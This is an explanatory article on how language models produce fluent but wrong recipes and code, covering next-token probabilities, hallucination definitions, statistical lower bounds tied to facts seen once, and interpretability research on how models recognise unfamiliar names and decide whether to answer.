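# Why language models produce fluent but wrong recipes and code, and how to check them

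## How a language model writes a recipe or a piece of code

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It calculates how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people ask them for both dinner recipes and working software. The answer is usually right for a standard chocolate chip cookie or a routine web request. On less common material, the text reads just as smoothly, but an oven temperature or a function name may be wrong. The way these models produce text explains much of this pattern.

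### Tokens and probabilities

A model works with tokens rather than words. A token is a short piece of text, generally longer than a character and shorter than a word, though many common words are single tokens. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The model processes code the same way as English, so brackets, indentation and function names become tokens too.

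At every step the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. This is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $t_i$ is the token in position $i$, and the bar means "given". The formula multiplies the probability of the first token by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. No term in it measures whether the text is true, so a wrong recipe can have a high probability if each piece follows readily from the ones before it.

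To produce text, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. In Krishnamurthy's example, the text so far is "The dog chased" and the vocabulary has only three words. The software draws "cat" about 66% of the time, "ball" 24% and "car" 10%. A setting called the sampling temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. At a temperature close to zero, the software picks the most probable token every time.

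### Where the probabilities come from

Most of the learning happens in pretraining, the first training stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on the use of such models in fundamental physics, gives a typical range of 10¹¹ to 10¹⁴ tokens. The training software scores each prediction with the cross-entropy loss. For a single token, this is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to reduce the average loss.

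A coin shows what this procedure aims at. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, supposes that 20 tosses give 17 heads and asks which probability of heads makes that outcome most likely. The answer is 17/20, or 0.85. Minimising cross-entropy applies the same principle to text. If 17 of every 20 cookie recipes in the training data continue "Preheat the oven to" with 350, the loss is lowest when the model gives 350 a probability of 0.85. More generally, as Izzo (2026) explains in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, the lowest possible loss belongs to a model that reproduces the frequencies of its training data:

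$$P(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by token})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

Real models only approach this, and how closely depends on the material. Izzo compared Pythia, a family of open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with its training text. The match was almost exact on a fifth of the sampled contexts. The closest matches were mostly templates and boilerplate, the routine code that recurs in nearly the same form in many programs. For the largest model, the median context in the best-matched tenth appeared about 22,000 times in the training data, while the median context in the worst-matched tenth appeared twice. In those rare contexts, the model tended to spread its probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a wrong one.

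That result needs careful interpretation because Pythia is tiny by 2026 standards and many of the rare contexts were ordinary prose, which could continue in many acceptable ways. A spread-out distribution in such prose doesn't indicate missing knowledge, but it is a problem where only one or two continuations are right.

Pretraining text carries no "true" or "false" labels. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses this fact to explain why some errors fade and others persist. Spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so larger models get them right. An arbitrary fact that few texts mention follows no such pattern, so models make errors on it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) derives a statistical lower bound on these errors.

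In post-training, developers then turn the pretrained model into an assistant by training it further on example answers, people's rankings of alternative answers, and rewards from automatic checks. For code, the check can be a compiler or a unit test, which is a small program that tests whether another piece of code gives the expected result. No program can check how a recipe's result tastes. The assistant still writes one token at a time, but post-training changes the probabilities, sometimes a great deal, so its answers no longer simply reflect the frequencies of its training text.

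### Two batches of cookies and two function calls

The sentence "Preheat the oven to __ °F and line a baking sheet with parchment" could appear in a recipe for chocolate chip cookies or for a version made with acorn flour, which few recipes use. A model might assign the following probabilities to candidates for the gap in each recipe. The numbers are invented, and each candidate counts as a single token for simplicity.

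| Oven temperature (°F) | Chocolate chip cookies | Acorn-flour cookies |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| 325 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 350 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 375 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

Suppose that acorn dough scorches above 300 °F. Sampling then gives a temperature that scorches it 83 times in 100. Lowering the sampling temperature makes the answers more consistent but less accurate. At a setting of 0.5, the share of 350 °F answers rises from 0.30 to about 0.40, and at settings close to zero every answer is 350 °F.

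Code has the same kind of gaps. To fetch something from the web and give up after ten seconds, a programmer using `requests`, a very popular Python library, can write `requests.get(url, timeout=10)`. In `tidefetch`, an imaginary library for downloading tide tables that has a handful of users, the developer happened to name the same setting `max_wait`. Names like these make up a library's API, the functions and parameters that a program uses to work with the library.

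| Parameter name | `requests.get(url, __=10)` | `tidefetch.load(station, __=10)` |
|---|---|---|
| `timeout` | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| `max_wait` | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| `deadline` | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| `time_limit` | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| `wait` | 0.01 | 0.10 |

For the rare library, the most likely name is the one that many other libraries use, and it is wrong. The call `tidefetch.load(station, timeout=10)` still looks like good Python because the brackets, the comma, the equals sign and the 10 follow patterns that hold across the whole language.

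Suppose the sentence about the oven has 14 tokens, counting its words, the number, the unit and the full stop, and each of the 13 tokens around the number has a probability of 0.9 in both recipes. If "350" has a probability of 0.85 for the chocolate chip cookies and 0.30 for the acorn ones, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.22 in the first recipe and 0.08 in the second. The geometric mean per token is 0.90 in the first and 0.83 in the second. The difference comes entirely from the probability of "350", which the reader can't see because the two sentences are worded identically and are equally fluent.

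A low training loss is also a poor guide to whether a recipe works, because cross-entropy gives every token the same weight. In *Losses that Cook*, Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2026) argue that leaving the eggs out of a carbonara or doubling the oven temperature can make a whole recipe unusable, even if the rest is fluent, so they tested other losses. Such errors involve a critical detail, meaning a single temperature, quantity or parameter name that ruins the result if it is wrong.

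Measurements on real models support parts of the toy example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that in step-by-step reasoning texts, the model had little uncertainty about most tokens and a lot about a minority. The near-certain tokens were often word endings and fragments of source code. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined stretches of text that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, typically six to eight tokens long. It measured how well a model's uncertainty separates those tokens from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false stretch but barely above 0.5 for the tokens after it. The uncertainty appears where the false detail begins, and the model then continues from that detail much as it would from a true one. The first-token signal varied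 heavily from one answer to the next, so it would be an unreliable warning of errors. The study also used four models from 2023 and tasks that involved neither recipes nor code.

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a newer and much larger model, how to use a nonexistent npm package called `dotenv-vault-lite`. Npm is the public registry from which JavaScript programmers install packages, which are published bundles of reusable code. The model replied with an install command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip about not publishing one's configuration files. The false name came from the request, but everything the model added was the sort of text that normally follows a real package's name.

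### What counts as a hallucination

Such output is usually called a hallucination, meaning it is plausible and fluently stated but false, or refers to something that does not exist. For code, Dasu and colleagues offer a practical test for telling hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. An error is an ordinary mistake if a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it depends on. A wrong loop bound in a sorting routine is an ordinary mistake, since the algorithm is real and only the bound needs correcting. Debugging can't fix a program that imports a module nobody ever wrote, so that error is a hallucination.

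The test also works fairly well for recipes. Too much salt in a soup is a misjudgement that any cook can correct on the next attempt. A recipe that relies on gluten in acorn flour to hold the dough together is based on a false claim, because acorn flour has no gluten. The oven temperature in the example is less clear-cut. It is a hallucination if the recipe presents 350 °F as the established setting for acorn flour, and closer to a misjudgement if the recipe offers it as a starting point to try. A borderline case in code is a call to a real function that is wrong for the purpose. Dasu and colleagues count that as a hallucination only when the model claims behaviour that the function does not have.

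Researchers disagree about which code errors count as hallucinations. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025) includes syntax errors and unfinished code. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) excludes syntax errors on the grounds that they resemble bad grammar more than false statements. Error rates from studies with such different definitions cannot be compared directly. Some critics reject the word "hallucination" itself. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) recounts the philosophical objection that a hallucinating person misperceives something, whereas a language model is indifferent to truth.

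Researchers also disagree about what standard to use when judging whether an output is false. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the text, while someone who studies factual questions would call it correct. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* therefore recommends that every study name its standard of truth. For code this is often easy, since the registry and the library itself show whether a name exists. For a recipe, the standard is a mixture of food chemistry, tested recipes and custom, and custom varies between kitchens.

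Liu and colleagues would also reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from a wrong internal picture of the world, leaving out confident answers that a model gives only because its training rewarded them. That definition is too narrow for studying causes, because it would settle in advance whether rewards for guessing produce hallucinations, which should be decided by evidence. The broader sense, which considers only the output, leaves that question open.

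### Why compare recipes with code

Recipes and programs are both ordered instructions that act on named things. *Learning Program Representations for Food Images and Cooking Recipes* (2022) rewrites recipes as programs in which ingredients are variables, actions such as whisking are functions, quantities and tools are parameters, and the result of one step is the input of a later one. In both recipes and programs, one wrong value early on can spoil everything that follows.

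Recipes and code are both plentiful in the text that trains language models. *Organize the Web* (2025), which sorts web pages for pretraining by subject, has one category for food, including recipes, and another for software development. In both recipes and code, some standard patterns recur constantly, while a great many others appear rarely. Thousands of cookie recipes share the same butter, sugar and 350 °F, just as thousands of programs share the same few lines for fetching a web page. Recipe1M, a large research collection of recipes, contains some 230,000 distinct ingredient names by automatic count, against 20,000 actions. Many of those names are probably variants of one another, but cooking verbs still appear in the training text far more often than most ingredients do.

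## The first explanation: too few examples in the training data

The acorn-flour recipe and the `tidefetch` call both fail at a detail that few texts mention, so the simplest explanation is that the training data contained too few relevant examples. In its strongest form, this explanation is a mathematical argument: even a model trained only on true statements that learns to predict them well must produce some false ones. Their share depends on how many facts the training data mentions only once.

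Kalai and Vempala (2024) first made this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. It concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from a rule. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A reader who hasn't come across that fact can't deduce it. Arithmetic and spelling follow rules that a model can learn, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for errors there.

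They deliberately left out the usual causes of error. In their simplified world, nothing changes, every training document is true and contains at most one arbitrary fact, and no user types a misleading prompt. The model still makes errors because people will keep writing about lunches that aren't in the training data, and a model that predicts text well has to reserve some probability for them. This helps a phone keyboard suggest "sandwich" after "tuna". But when software generates whole sentences from the same probabilities, the reserved share goes to made-up lunches, nearly all of which are false.

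The reasoning depends on calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains on about 30% of those days. This is a modest requirement, because a forecaster can meet it by giving the yearly average chance of rain every morning, without knowing anything about the next day's weather.

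### Writing valid text and recognising it

In their 2026 *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues reach a more general result by comparing two tasks, producing valid text and recognising it. The comparison has four steps:

1. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a valid set, $V$, and an error set, $E$. A text with even one falsehood belongs in $E$. "I don't know" counts as valid.
2. Build a test from them. Half of the items are valid texts, in the proportions in which they occur in real writing. The other half are errors, each equally likely.
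3. Use the language model to mark the test. If the model gives a text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, the mark is "valid". Otherwise the mark is "error".
4. Count how often the marks are wrong. This is the misclassification rate.

Nobody has to train a separate marker, because every language model already supplies the probabilities for step 3.

Suppose the test covers only the acorn-flour cookies, the five temperatures in the earlier table are the only plausible answers, and correct recipes always use 300 °F. Then 300 °F makes up half of the test, and each of the four wrong temperatures makes up an eighth. The marker accepts only temperatures with a probability above the cut-off of 1/4, so it accepts 350 °F, at 0.30, and rejects the rest, including 325 °F, which is at exactly 1/4. It wrongly accepts 350 °F, an eighth of the test, and wrongly rejects 300 °F,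 half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 0.625.

The article's Theorem 1 connects this rate to the errors a model makes when it writes:

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \times \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid texts and errors. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration at the cut-off $1/|E|$. It equals $|\hat{p}(T) - p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above the cut-off, $\hat{p}(T)$ is their share of the model's output, and $p(T)$ is their share of real writing. The theorem holds for any language model, but it assumes that the real writing is free of errors.

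For the acorn cookies, $\delta$ is 0.30, because 30% of the time the model writes 350 °F, which never appears in correct recipes. The bound is 2 × 0.625 − 0.25 − 0.30 = 0.70, and the model's error rate was 0.83.

A well-trained model has a much smaller $\delta$. Take a question with one right answer and 364 wrong ones, such as a person's birthday, so that $|V|/|E|$ is 1/364. If a model is 90% accurate at telling valid answers from invalid ones, its misclassification rate is 0.10. With a $\delta$ of 0.01, the error rate of the answers it generates is at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.19.

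The factor of 2 comes from the way the test mixes valid texts and errors. An error that the marker wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is more than twice as much. Valid texts that the marker wrongly rejects make up half as much of the test as they do of real writing. If $\delta$ is small, the model has to place about as much probability below the cut-off as real writing does. Valid texts can account for only a little of that probability, since at most $|V|$ of them are below the cut-off and each gets at most $1/|E|$. The rest goes to errors.

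Pretraining should make $\delta$ small. Suppose the texts above the cut-off made up 40% of a model's output but only 30% of real writing. Scaling their probabilities down slightly, and the others up, would reduce the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that the slope of the loss under this rescaling is exactly $\delta$ in size. Training that keeps reducing the loss should therefore leave $\delta$ small, provided the model is flexible enough to rescale its probabilities this way.

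Too little training data is only one possible cause of misclassification. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model would continue "She lost it and was completely out of" based only on "out of", so it would make the same prediction if the sentence began with "He". Since one sentence needs "her mind" and the other "his mind", the model would be wrong at least half the time over the two, however many examples it was trained on. Modern models have their own weaknesses of this sort, which can also affect well-known dishes and standard code.

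### Facts that appear only once

A lack of training examples matters most where there is no pattern to learn. If a person's birthday is absent from the training data, the trained model can't depend on it, so the proof in Kalai and colleagues treats the birthday as if it were picked at random after training. On such questions, the marker that classifies answers as right or wrong is mistaken half the time. The proof doubles this error rate, so the result is the full share of questions whose answers are missing from the training data.

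That share is unknown, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate it from the training data. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 mentions of birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one mention is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining ones don't include that birthday. The next mention that someone writes should therefore also have about a 20% chance of being new. This 20% is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once in the data.

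The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If the other 8,000 mentions belonged to 400 celebrities with 20 mentions each, 83% of the people in the data would appear only once, but the rate would still be 0.20.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

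where sr is the singleton rate, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know".

Roughly, the formula means that a calibrated pretrained model gets at least 20% of birthdays wrong when the singleton rate is 0.20. The exact bound is informative only with far more data than the example has. At 10,000 mentions, the sampling term, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, is about 0.90, which exceeds the singleton rate and puts the bound below zero. At 100 million mentions, 20 million of them singletons, the sampling term shrinks to 0.015, and the bound is about 0.18 minus $\delta$.

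The older bound in Kalai and Vempala subtracts only $7/\sqrt{n}$ for sampling, or 0.07 at 10,000 mentions, but it also subtracts 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. The second term is negligible for lunches, which allow an enormous number of false combinations. For birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which again makes the bound uninformative.

The errors need not fall on the singletons. Kalai and colleagues describe a procedure that memorises every fact in the training data, including those that appear only once, and picks a random answer for the others. It abstains at exactly the rate found in the training distribution. This procedure is perfectly calibrated, and at 100 million mentions its error rate would be at most about 0.20, so no one could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models. It also shows why adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text isn't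 enough. A calibrated model learns to abstain as often as the training text does, and still guesses at the remaining unknown facts.

The lower bound on the error rate is zero for national capitals, which all appear many times in the training data, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound is high for facts that appear only once, such as a date of death in a single obituary.

### The bounds in the kitchen and in code

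Neither paper applies its bounds to recipes or programs, so what follows is inference. Recipes and programs differ mainly in $|V|/|E|$, the ratio of valid answers to errors. Suppose 20 combinations of oven temperature and baking time are plausible for a cookie, and 8 of them give a good result. The ratio is 8/12, or 0.67. Even a misclassification rate of 0.30 then gives a bound below zero. In a program, a parameter with one correct name and 49 plausible wrong ones has a ratio of 1/49, or 0.02, and the same misclassification rate gives a bound of 0.58.

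A bound below zero means only that this theorem can't rule out a model that always gets the cookies right. The recipes may still be bad. A cook who picked one of those 20 combinations at random would spoil the batch 12 times in 20. The bound is stronger for a recipe with a narrow margin, such as the acorn cookies, where one temperature in five works.

Programs are also more likely to contain an error because they often need several exact names. If a program uses ten unfamiliar parameters and the model gets each wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of such programs will contain at least one wrong name.

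The singleton bound fits recipes and code less well than it fits birthdays, because it assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others. Baking temperatures depend on sugar, moisture and thickness, so a model could learn something about acorn flour from recipes that use chestnut or almond flour. Parameter names also follow conventions. A model that has never seen a small library will often be right to guess `timeout`, so its error rate can be lower than the bound for arbitrary facts, although relying on convention misleads it about `tidefetch`. If thin coverage is the main cause of errors, they should cluster in details that are both rarely mentioned and unconventional.

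### Experiments with single-occurrence facts

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They started with 20,000 true film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They repeated some records more than others, then drew 5,000 training examples from this set. They used these examples to train bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each model then generated 5,000 records, and any that wasn't among the true records counted as a hallucination.

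The hallucination rate rose and fell with the singleton rate, as the theory implies. Miao and Kearns then made the models less calibrated without changing the singleton rate by counting some training examples one extra time. Doing this for 312 examples, about 6% of the data, halved the hallucination rate in some cases.

However, bigram models are a crude stand-in. Such a model generates a director without using the actors listed earlier, so it can join parts of two true records into a false one. Miao and Kearns found that, other things being equal, models that used more of the preceding text generally hallucinated less. Some of the errors must therefore come from the model's short context rather than from missing facts.

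Their other experiments used four small language models from around 2019 and 2020, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2. They fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on artificial biographies with seven details each, such as a birth date, a college and an employer. The singleton rate ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models learned faster and hallucinated less when there were fewer singletons.

To test the effect of miscalibration, they trained the smaller T5 on data with a singleton rate of 27.65%, normally at first, then with 5% of the examples given ten times the usual weight towards the end. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40% while miscalibration rose. However, the model's answers to direct questions would have kept improving without the extra weighting.

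With GPT-2, timing had the opposite effect. Extra weighting at the end increased hallucination, while extra weighting at the start reduced it by 8–10%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum error rate. Miscalibration can allow a model to make fewer errors, but it can also make the model confident in false statements. The GPT-2 result deserves more attention than the T5 one because most of today's chat models share GPT-2's left-to-right design.

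The experiments support the link between single-occurrence facts and hallucination in simple, structured data. They didn't use recipes or code, and the four small models, fine-tuned on data about invented people, are very different from a current assistant.

### Earlier evidence from rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on quiz questions varies with the number of relevant documents in its training data. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when the training data held around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it held around 10,000.

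The questions about rare facts do not seem to have been harder in themselves, because Kandpal and colleagues found that people who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, which made up about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both versions did badly on questions that had only had a few.

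This is the best evidence in the early work that coverage in the training data causes the difference, though the document counts were rough. In a sample of 300 documents counted as relevant, a third contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) found a similar pattern using a different measure of rarity, the number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page. It tested models on *PopQA*, a set of 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. When the models lacked an answer, they often gave the most common answer of the right type, such as "red" for a question about a colour. A model that gives 350 °F as the oven temperature for every unfamiliar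 recipe makes the same kind of error.

Both studies counted only correct answers, so "I don't know" scored the same as a confident wrong answer. They show that rare facts are hard for models, but not that models hallucinate about them.

The models are also old. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated from them and estimated that a model would need roughly a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare questions without outside help. Models have since improved a great deal on average, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare and specialised knowledge persist.

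### Where the explanation stops

The theorems set a minimum error rate for calibrated models that have only been pretrained, but a model can avoid it by abstaining. A model that answers every question about a birthday with "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with Theorem 1 because the model is badly miscalibrated. If real writing always gives a date, the model puts all its probability on a response that never occurs there, so $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. OpenAI accordingly rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable.

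Post-training can move a model in this direction. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test before reinforcement learning (training with rewards) and noticeably less so afterwards. These results are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because choosing among given answers is a different task from writing. In practice assistants still guess, which the *Nature* article attributes to how tests are scored.

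Retrieval also helps when training examples are scarce. It places documents in the input before the model answers, so the model no longer depends on what it memorised. In the PopQA study, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph beat GPT-3 without retrieval on questions about the least popular subjects. A coding assistant that opens the documentation of `tidefetch` can copy `max_wait` from it, even if no training document mentioned the library.

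Thin coverage also does not explain some well-known hallucinations. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although real publications tend to appear many times in the training data, such as on the author's web page, in catalogues and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore expect few of these to appear only once, and suspect that models lack the capacity to store so many titles. Software packages probably also appear many times, since their developers want people to find them. If so, a shortage of examples may explain why a model gets a parameter wrong in an obscure package better than it explains why a model invents a whole package.

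*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) provides direct evidence that a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored. It analysed 4 million responses from 13 models to separate facts a model had never encoded from facts it had encoded but failed to recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts in the benchmark. Many of the remaining errors were failures of recall, which were most common for rare facts and for questions that asked about a fact in reverse. Letting the models reason before answering corrected a substantial share of these failures. The models still made more errors on rare facts, but the training data had often contained enough examples for them to learn those facts.

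## The second explanation: the model fails to recognise what it does not know

A model that lacks a fact can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer, but only if it has an internal signal that the fact is missing. According to the second explanation, models do have such a signal, which tracks how familiar a name or topic is. They hallucinate when the signal is wrong, or when it is right but affects the answer too little.

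### How a familiar name can switch off "I don't know"

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced this process inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model. They looked at features, which are patterns of internal activity that roughly correspond to concepts, such as a sport or an unfamiliar name. When they used the model as a plain text predictor, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When they used it as an assistant and asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a person.

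The researchers explained the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These push the model towards an apology.
2. A personal name activates "unknown name" features by default, which strengthen that push.
3. A famous name, such as Michael Jordan, also activates "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the other two groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

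Artificially strengthening the "known answer" features made the model name a seemingly random sport when asked about Batkin. Weakening them when it was asked about Jordan sometimes made it output words such as "Underspecified".

The same process can go wrong without any interference. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features, although the model couldn't supply a correct title. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

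These experiments support the account but leave it incomplete. The researchers had to change the features far beyond their usual levels to get clear effects, and activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

### Similar features in open models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, two open model families. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One feature was active mostly on unknown names of all four types. It responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", so a small change to a famous name could be enough to activate it.

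To test whether such features affect answers, the researchers added them to the model's internal activity, a technique called steering:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at one point inside the model, $d$ is the direction that corresponds to the feature, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Adding the "unknown" feature made the smallest Gemma model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "known" feature made it invent details about a nonexistent player it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The features came from the pretrained model but also worked in the chat version, which suggests that post-training used a signal that already existed.

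Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but not that the model normally relies on it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the Gemma experiment. Steering again had a strong effect, raising abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%, but it pushed the feature far outside its natural range. When they set the feature to a high value within that range, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

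Gemma abstained about 28 points more often on questions about unknown names than on matched questions about known ones. Copying the feature's value from an unknown name to its known partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, or about 3 points, and this too could have been chance. A similar test on a feature for refusing instructions showed a clear effect within the natural range, so the method can detect one.

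This is a serious objection to treating any single feature as the switch, but the signal could still be spread across many features. Che and Li also tested a broader measure of familiarity and got opposite results from two models. In Llama, copying the measure from unknown names to known ones reproduced 89% of the gap in abstention, but removing it from the unknown ones eliminated only 7%. In Gemma, the figures were 27% and 61%.

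### A signal with little effect on the answer

The evidence that models carry information about familiarity is much stronger than the evidence about how they use it. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters about famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. A simple classifier used the models' internal activity before they wrote anything to separate famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.99 out of 1. It separated famous athletes from obscure but real ones equally well, so it wasn't just detecting odd spellings.

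The models almost never used this information. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers about athletes concerned obscure or invented people, but only two answers were refusals and one was hedged. The models also made mistakes about famous athletes. Even under lenient grading, the smallest model gave consistently correct answers for only 6 of the 42, and the largest for 33. The smaller models often identified the athlete correctly and then added invented achievements. This was a small study of one model family, but it shows clearly that a model can recognise a name without having correct facts about the person.

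Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the point at which the signal loses its influence. They tested ten models from five families on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before the first word of each answer, they compared the model's score for the likeliest token that begins an answer, $z_{\text{answer}}$, with its score for the likeliest token that begins an abstention:

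$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

When $\Delta$ is positive, the answering token is more probable than the abstaining one. In one example $\Delta$ was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable ($e^{3.25} \approx 26$). Across the ten models, $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so their outputs did reflect the difference. But $\Delta$ was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst.

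Nguyen and colleagues found that parts of a model that favour answering tend to act in the earlier layers, while parts that favour abstaining act later and often fail to reverse the result. They trained a small additional program on the activity of these parts, and its decisions about whether to answer were 12.2 points more accurate than the models' own. The models therefore contained information about when to answer that they weren't using.

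This differs from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining was the default and familiar names overrode it. The difference may come from the models' post-training or from the questions, since a question without a definite answer differs from one about an unknown person. Either way, the Claude mechanism may not operate in every assistant.

### Inventing instead of repeating

Questions about things that don't exist directly test the signal, because any specific answer is false. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts containing made-up names, such as "The following 25 manga were drawn by Haru Tanemura". No model in the Pythia family abstained. Models with fewer than a billion parameters often repeated themselves to fill the list, and they invented about 15% of their entries. The larger models invented over 30%.

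Ivgi and colleagues called repetition and invention "fallback behaviours", which a model produces when it has no good continuation. Models made the same shift from repetition to invention as they were trained on more text, and again after they were trained to follow instructions. Random sampling also reduced repetition but increased invention. The stronger models' errors were therefore harder to notice, because a list of 25 plausible titles isn't obviously broken in the way that a list repeating one title ten times is.

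The prompts asked for up to 25 items, which pushed the models to continue. Most Pythia models also had no post-training that might have taught them to decline. The study shows what happens when nothing stops a capable model from continuing, and is weaker evidence about current assistants.

### PhantomBench

*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger test of this kind, with newer models. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 nonexistent concepts from the parts of real ones. Of these, 36,901 are medical, scientific and legal terms. They made these by replacing about half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends such as "entermolecule", which comes from "enteric" and "macromolecule". The other 25,510 are names of events, works and places that combine a common pattern with a more specific element, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner".

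The researchers then searched for every candidate in Dolma, a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text, and discarded any that appeared there. Two people rated a sample and found the invented concepts about as plausible as rare real ones, although the invented names of events and works seemed less specific. A concept missing from Dolma may still exist, particularly if someone coined it after the collection ends in 2023.

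Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the full set, and 15 others answered questions about parts of it. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response abstained or attempted an answer, and every attempt counted as a hallucination.

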